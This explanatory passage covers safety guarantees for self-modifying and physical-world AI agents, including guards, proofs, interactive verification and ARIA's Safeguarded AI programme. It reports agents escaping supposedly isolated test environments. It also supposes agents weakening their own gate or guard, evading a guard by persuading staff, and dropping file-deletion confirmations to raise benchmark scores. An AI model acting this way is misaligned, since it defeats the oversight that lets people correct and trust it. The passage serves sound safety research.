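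Wang and colleagues compared the policies in numerical experiments. When the agent could change its family of rules, Two-Gate accepted a few early changes and then stopped at a lower error on test data. The utility-only policies kept adding complexity, and their test performance got worse.

This is the problem of overfitting, and it may not predict what happens to large neural networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theory suggests, despite their enormous capacity. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, but success on past data no longer ensures success for every possible source of data. In practice, it is also hard to calculate a useful limit on the capacity of a programming agent that can add tools, memory and planning steps.

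Two-Gate has to stay fixed too, because an agent that gains by adding capacity also gains by weakening the gate that forbids it. Wang and colleagues suggest that every change to the gate should preserve the capacity limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of how to verify the checker itself.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to safety. Developers correct an AI system by giving it feedback, which works only if the system still learns from feedback in the intended way. A self-modification could raise an agent's performance while making later corrections less effective. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how often this happens.

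### Properties outside the score

The results above measure how well agents perform tasks, not whether modifying themselves makes them more or less likely to, for example, carry out a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes in their sandboxed experiments and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could amplify a fault over successive generations.

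With an archive of all versions, researchers could measure such drift fairly easily by running the same safety test on every ancestor of the final agent. They would have to compare each version with the first as well as with its parent. If each change lowers an agent's refusal rate for harmful requests by half a percentage point, a test with a few hundred requests will probably not detect any single step. But after 40 changes the total loss is 20 points, which the same test would detect.

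Rare failures are harder to detect. In the experiment with integrals, Wu and colleagues saw no bad acceptances in 2,000 series, but they calculate that the true rate could still be about 1 in 500. A gate based on averages may accept a change that causes rare failures, even severe ones. Suppose a change lets an agent solve two more tasks in every hundred, but also makes it delete a user's files once in 100,000 tasks. The gate would correctly certify an improvement because the average score rises. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit such catastrophic losses.

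A designer can add a safety test to the gate, and the same statistics then apply to the safety score. But Gumbau Mezquita proved that an agent can pass every test and still behave badly elsewhere, so evidence about untested behaviour has to be indirect. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on a benchmark it had never used are a reason to expect gains on other programming tasks, because these tasks need similar skills. There is less reason to expect gains in safety. An agent that stopped asking for confirmation before deleting files might well score higher on a programming benchmark, because nobody is there to answer.

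## What a proof about an AI agent's behaviour would guarantee

A proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow, including very rare ones, whereas testing only shows how an agent behaves in the situations somebody tried. Some researchers therefore want proofs about AI agents that act in the physical world. Much of the dispute over such proofs is about what they have to assume.

### The form of the guarantee

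Let P be the agent's program, M a model of how the world responds to it, A a list of further assumptions, and S the specification. The guarantee then has this form:

For every course of events: if it follows M, if A holds, and if P chooses the agent's actions, then S is satisfied.

Suppose an AI agent controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, which overflows at 100 cm. Every minute, a neural network uses forecasts of demand and electricity prices to propose turning the pump on or off. A few lines of ordinary code, called the guard, then turn the pump off if the gauge reads 90 cm or more, whatever the network proposes.

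| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| M | The level rises by at most 2 cm per minute with the pump on, and does not rise with the pump off. |
| A | The gauge is never wrong by more than 1 cm, and the level starts at 93 cm or below. |
| P | The network proposes and the guard has the last word. |
| S | The level never goes above 100 cm. |

The proof uses the invariant that the level is never above 93 cm. If the gauge reads less than 90 cm, the true level is below 91 cm, so a minute of pumping leaves it below 93 cm. If the gauge reads 90 cm or more, the pump is off and the level does not rise. The level therefore never passes 93 cm, and S holds.

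### How the theorem can hold while harm occurs

The town can still come to harm in four ways, and the theorem remains true in all of them:

- M is wrong. Rain gets in through a broken hatch, so the level rises with the pump off and the tank overflows.
- A fails. The gauge sticks at 80 cm, so the guard never acts and the pump can run until the tank overflows.
- S omits something that mattered. The network keeps the pump off while electricity is expensive, and firefighters find the tank empty.
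- P is no longer what runs. An update raises the guard's limit from 90 cm to 99 cm, and the level can now reach almost 102 cm.

Assumptions can fail even when people rely on them for safety. In 2026, AI agents got outside test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated.

Fixing a gap in the guarantee often requires another assumption. To stop the tank from running dry, we could add a minimum level to S and have the guard turn the pump on when the gauge reads 20 cm or less. But the new proof works only if the pump supplies water at least as fast as the town uses it, so M has to include that assumption, which could be false during a large fire.

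If the agent can edit the guard, the proof is about the wrong program. P then has to include the agent's ability to make edits, and the invariant has to include the condition that no edit weakens the guard, as in the MIU-system with a gate.

A theorem of this form can also be true and guarantee nothing. If M and A contradict each other, no course of events satisfies both, so the theorem holds for every program and every specification. Someone therefore has to check that at least one possible situation satisfies both M and A, and preferably that the real one does.

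Some guarantees give a probability instead, for example that the chance of an overflow in any year is below one in a million. But that figure is calculated from M. If there is a 1% chance that M leaves out something that will cause an overflow this year, the real risk is about 1%, however small the proved figure is.

### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI that is more capable than people. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including the untested ones that an adversary would look for. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement in a sound formal system. People also don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. They mention a proof checker for the formal language Metamath that has only 300 lines of code.

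"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI produce proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in his 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and suitable hardware does not run programs without an acceptable proof. "Provable contracts" would apply the same rule to the actions of drones, laboratories and factories. "Meta-contracts" would restrict how anyone can create or change these contracts.

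Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect most of this code to be neural networks, because they consider language models too messy internally to verify easily. They propose training a network to discover an algorithm, extracting the algorithm, and rewriting it as ordinary code with a proof. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that people will still have to deal with the risks of the machine-learning systems that remain.

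In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general approach, guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can audit. In the tank example, M and A together are the world model, S is the safety specification, and the verifier is whatever produces the proof about P.

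Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather list the possible threats and examine each directly. Moving the problem can still help, because people can criticise a written model and compare it with observations. But without good evidence for the model, the proof cannot be the main reason to believe that a system is safe.

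Omohundro points out that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so the halting problem is not a good objection to these proposals.

Omohundro goes too far, however, when he argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safe system has a proof of its safety. The theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that are true in every model of the axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a search for a contradiction in its own axioms will never find one, because that statement is false in some non-standard models. Designers can usually avoid programs whose safety depends on such a statement, so the exception matters little in practice.

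### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but not to prove that the landing would succeed. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

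Omohundro answers that engineers already have good models. They build bridges using precise rules about loads and materials, they know when these rules apply, and their bridges rarely collapse. A proof assistant could check that a design follows the rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer's claim that it does.

Another commenter objected that these rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that follows every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants proofs against every attack in a specified class. Such a proof would not cover an attack that nobody thought to include in the class.

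I think the strongest argument against relying on a world model is that an AI searching for the best plan that passes verification may tend to find plans that exploit the model's errors, whereas an ordinary machine encounters those errors only by chance. This is because a plan can look both safe and unusually effective precisely where the model is wrong.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to simulate. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting conditions. A team at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

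Omohundro points out that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring. If friction is negligible, x is the distance from the resting position, v is the speed, m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring, then this quantity, the energy, never changes:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy E is an invariant and ½mv² cannot be negative, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting position. An upper limit on E is enough to bound the motion forever, even if we don't know exactly where the weight started.

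So Dickson's objections about complexity and data apply only when no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubted that one exists for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems will be hard to predict, but said people can still constrain them and prove that the systems stay within those constraints.

### The DNA example

What a proof guarantees depends heavily on the chosen specification, as machines that make DNA to order illustrate. Tegmark and Omohundro write that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and that an AI should not produce a biochemical design unless the design is provably safe for people. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years.

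In his reply, Omohundro describes a simpler rule, under which the machine would make a sequence only if an authority had approved and digitally signed it. If someone tampered with the machine, it would erase the cryptographic keys it needs to operate.

This rule is easy to state formally, and a proof that the machine follows it could be useful because nobody could then use the machine to make an unapproved virus. But the proof would not show that the approved sequences are harmless. If the authority signs a dangerous one by mistake, the machine will make it and still satisfy its specification. Omohundro's reply therefore defends a more modest proposal than the one Dickson attacked. A commenter on Dickson's post complained that he had ignored such narrower proposals, but the 2023 paper also makes the stronger claim.

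Even if a proof is correct, its users need to know that it describes the machine they are using. Dickson points out that they would have to inspect the hardware for defects and hidden changes, which someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot do. Omohundro would use tamper detection and a secure record of each component's history. Users would then rely less on the machine's owner and more on its manufacturer and whoever installed the detectors.

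Dickson's other objection is about timing. He accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon help with models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. He thinks only a superintelligence would make enough difference, and that by the time one exists it would be too late. Omohundro calls timing the biggest challenge. He expects society to replace its insecure infrastructure only after large AI-powered attacks, and wants detailed plans to be ready by then.

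### What people can prove about neural networks

The water tank proof uses no facts about the network. Without the guard, we would have to prove that the network itself never runs the pump when the tank is too full. Such properties usually have the form "for all inputs within these limits, the output stays within those limits".

A tiny network is enough to show why this is difficult. It has two inputs, a and b, which each lie between 0 and 1, and two units that replace any negative number by 0. Its output is:

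y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1. A quick method is to calculate the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method ignores that the two units cannot both be positive.

An exact method considers separate cases. If a is at least b, the second unit is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first unit is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. This proves the property, but each extra unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools therefore use quick bounds where they can and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too weak.

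In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method based on such cases to prove properties of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They also proved that verifying properties of this type is NP-complete. Later tools have proved some properties of an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but for inputs in which only a limited set of pixels could change.

Language models are much larger. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small one, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that many proofs treat the numbers in a network as exact, although computers round them. A proof can allow for rounding errors by leaving a margin, but this makes the proof harder to find.

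Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof, from ongoing work, that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Like Katz's result, this concerns the hardest cases, which a designer might be able to avoid.

Even with better tools, we could not prove that a language model is safe, because nobody has a suitable specification of safety. A formula for "the output is at most 1" is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for "the answer will not mislead the reader". A proof that the answer stays the same when a few letters in the question change would not rule out a misleading answer.

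For networks that control physical equipment, certificates are a more promising method. A certificate is a mathematical object that implies the required property and is easier to check than to find. The invariant for the water tank is a simple example. A power grid has too many variables for anyone to guess an invariant, but people can train a second neural network to produce one. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's research plan from May 2026, describes this approach as a promising alternative where a direct proof about a neural controller may be out of reach.

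The certificate must still be correct in every state the model allows. Checking this can require a proof about both networks, so the method works best when they are fairly small.

### Proving the guard instead of the agent

With a guard, developers can retrain or replace the tank's network without redoing the proof. A proof about the network itself would cover only one set of weights, and each change would require either a new proof or an argument that the old one still applies. The guard is a major advantage for an agent that modifies itself, because the guarantee holds through any change to the network as long as the guard stays the same and keeps control of the pump.

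Ammann describes a more elaborate design with a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a backup controller that can take over. The proof covers all three together. Tegmark and Omohundro would require the AI to supply a proof that each proposed action is safe. The guard would then only have to check the proof, so it could allow a much wider range of actions than a fixed limit does.

A guard works only under certain conditions, and the water tank happens to meet them:

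- The guard must notice danger early enough. If it read the gauge once an hour, the pump could add 120 cm between readings.
- A safe action must be available. Turning off the pump always prevents an overflow in the model, but if a fire uses water faster than the pump supplies it, nothing the guard does will keep the tank from emptying.
- The agent must have no way around the guard. If it can also send messages to the staff, it might persuade someone to open another valve.

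The last condition is the hardest to meet for an agent that can browse the internet, write software and talk to people. A guard can easily ensure that the agent deletes files only in one folder. But to stop the agent from giving harmful advice, the guard would have to judge the advice, which may be as hard as giving good advice.

One of Omohundro's critics made a similar point about software. It is realistic to prove that a program resists attacks, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because that would require a model of every system the program might affect, including faults nobody has found.

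Limiting AI to producing verified tools doesn't avoid this difficulty either. Hatfield-Dodds points out that someone can ask a tool which action would be best, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat. The tool has then become an agent, and a proof that it works correctly as a tool doesn't cover the effects of its actions.

### A weak verifier and a strong prover

A guard may have far less computing power than the agent it checks. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes to address this with interactive proofs, a method from complexity theory. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover a series of random questions. If the prover's claim is false, the verifier will almost certainly detect this from the answers.

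Carlson gives the example of a colour-blind verifier with two wallets. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier repeatedly hides the wallets behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks which is which. If the wallets look the same to the prover, he has a 50% chance of guessing right each time. The chance that he guesses correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers can convince the verifier of a difference she cannot see.

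Another protocol that Carlson cites counts the solutions of a logical formula. Suppose we want to know how many ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 make "x or y" true. Let g(x, y) = x + y − xy, which is 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the four values of g gives the right answer, 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the answer is 4. The verifier can expose the lie as follows:

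1. The verifier asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To support the false claim, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, so the prover now has to claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
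3. The verifier asks for a formula for g(5, y). The true one is 5 − 4y, but the prover has to send one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as 5 + y.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 12, but the verifier calculates that g(5, 7) = −23 and rejects the claim.

The verifier accepts only formulas for straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point. If the verifier picks at random from a million numbers, a prover that sends the wrong line has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected in each round. For formulas with 100 variables, a similar protocol takes 100 rounds, whereas checking every combination of values would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The prover still has to do the long calculation, so the method cannot establish anything the AI cannot work out.

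Carlson hopes people could use such proofs to verify the first generation of highly capable AI, which would then verify the next generation, and so on. The requirements he lists include a property to verify, a way to represent it mathematically, and a protocol that works for that representation. He also says the systems controlling the AI's behaviour would have to belong to provably reliable classes. He calls the resulting argument a weak proof, because the field has no precise definition of "safety".

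The missing representation is a serious gap. Random questions expose a false count because a prover that lies about the total must then give wrong answers almost everywhere. Carlson's other main example, a test for prime numbers, works for a similar reason. If a number is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible random choices reveal this. Unsafe behaviour may be much rarer, so random tests could easily miss it.

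An interactive proof could avoid this problem if someone expressed "no input leads to harm" as a suitable mathematical claim about the agent's program, which again requires M, A and S. The protocol can make the chance of accepting a false claim as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but this figure does not include the chance that the claim leaves out something important.

### The Safeguarded AI programme and the cost of proof

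The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work, for example in running electricity grids, under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the selection of a team that would have received £18 million to develop specialised AI because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems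 and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser.

Ammann's plan moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has dropped a large part of the work that might have shown whether guarantees for physical systems are practical. The reasons for this change do not show that such guarantees are impossible.

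On 4 September 2026, ARIA opened a new call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise take too much work. ARIA's updated *Safeguarded AI* says teams will work in eight-week cycles and a separate partner will attack each finished system. This is a good test because the attackers can also look for faults in the proofs' assumptions. There is some reason for optimism, since Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers in an earlier American programme, including on a helicopter.

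AI has already reduced the work of finding some proofs, as lean-zip shows. It is less clear how much it has reduced the effort of verifying large systems. According to ARIA, the idea that AI can make highly secure, verified software practical at scale is a hypothesis to test, and Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

If proofs were easier to produce, an AI could look for a new one after every change to P, which would help keep the guarantee up to date. Easier proofs would not by themselves make M more accurate or S more complete. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and check. Her plan therefore includes tools that search for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and monitors that compare the model with what happens while the system runs. For the water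 tank, such a monitor could raise an alarm if the level rose while the pump was off.
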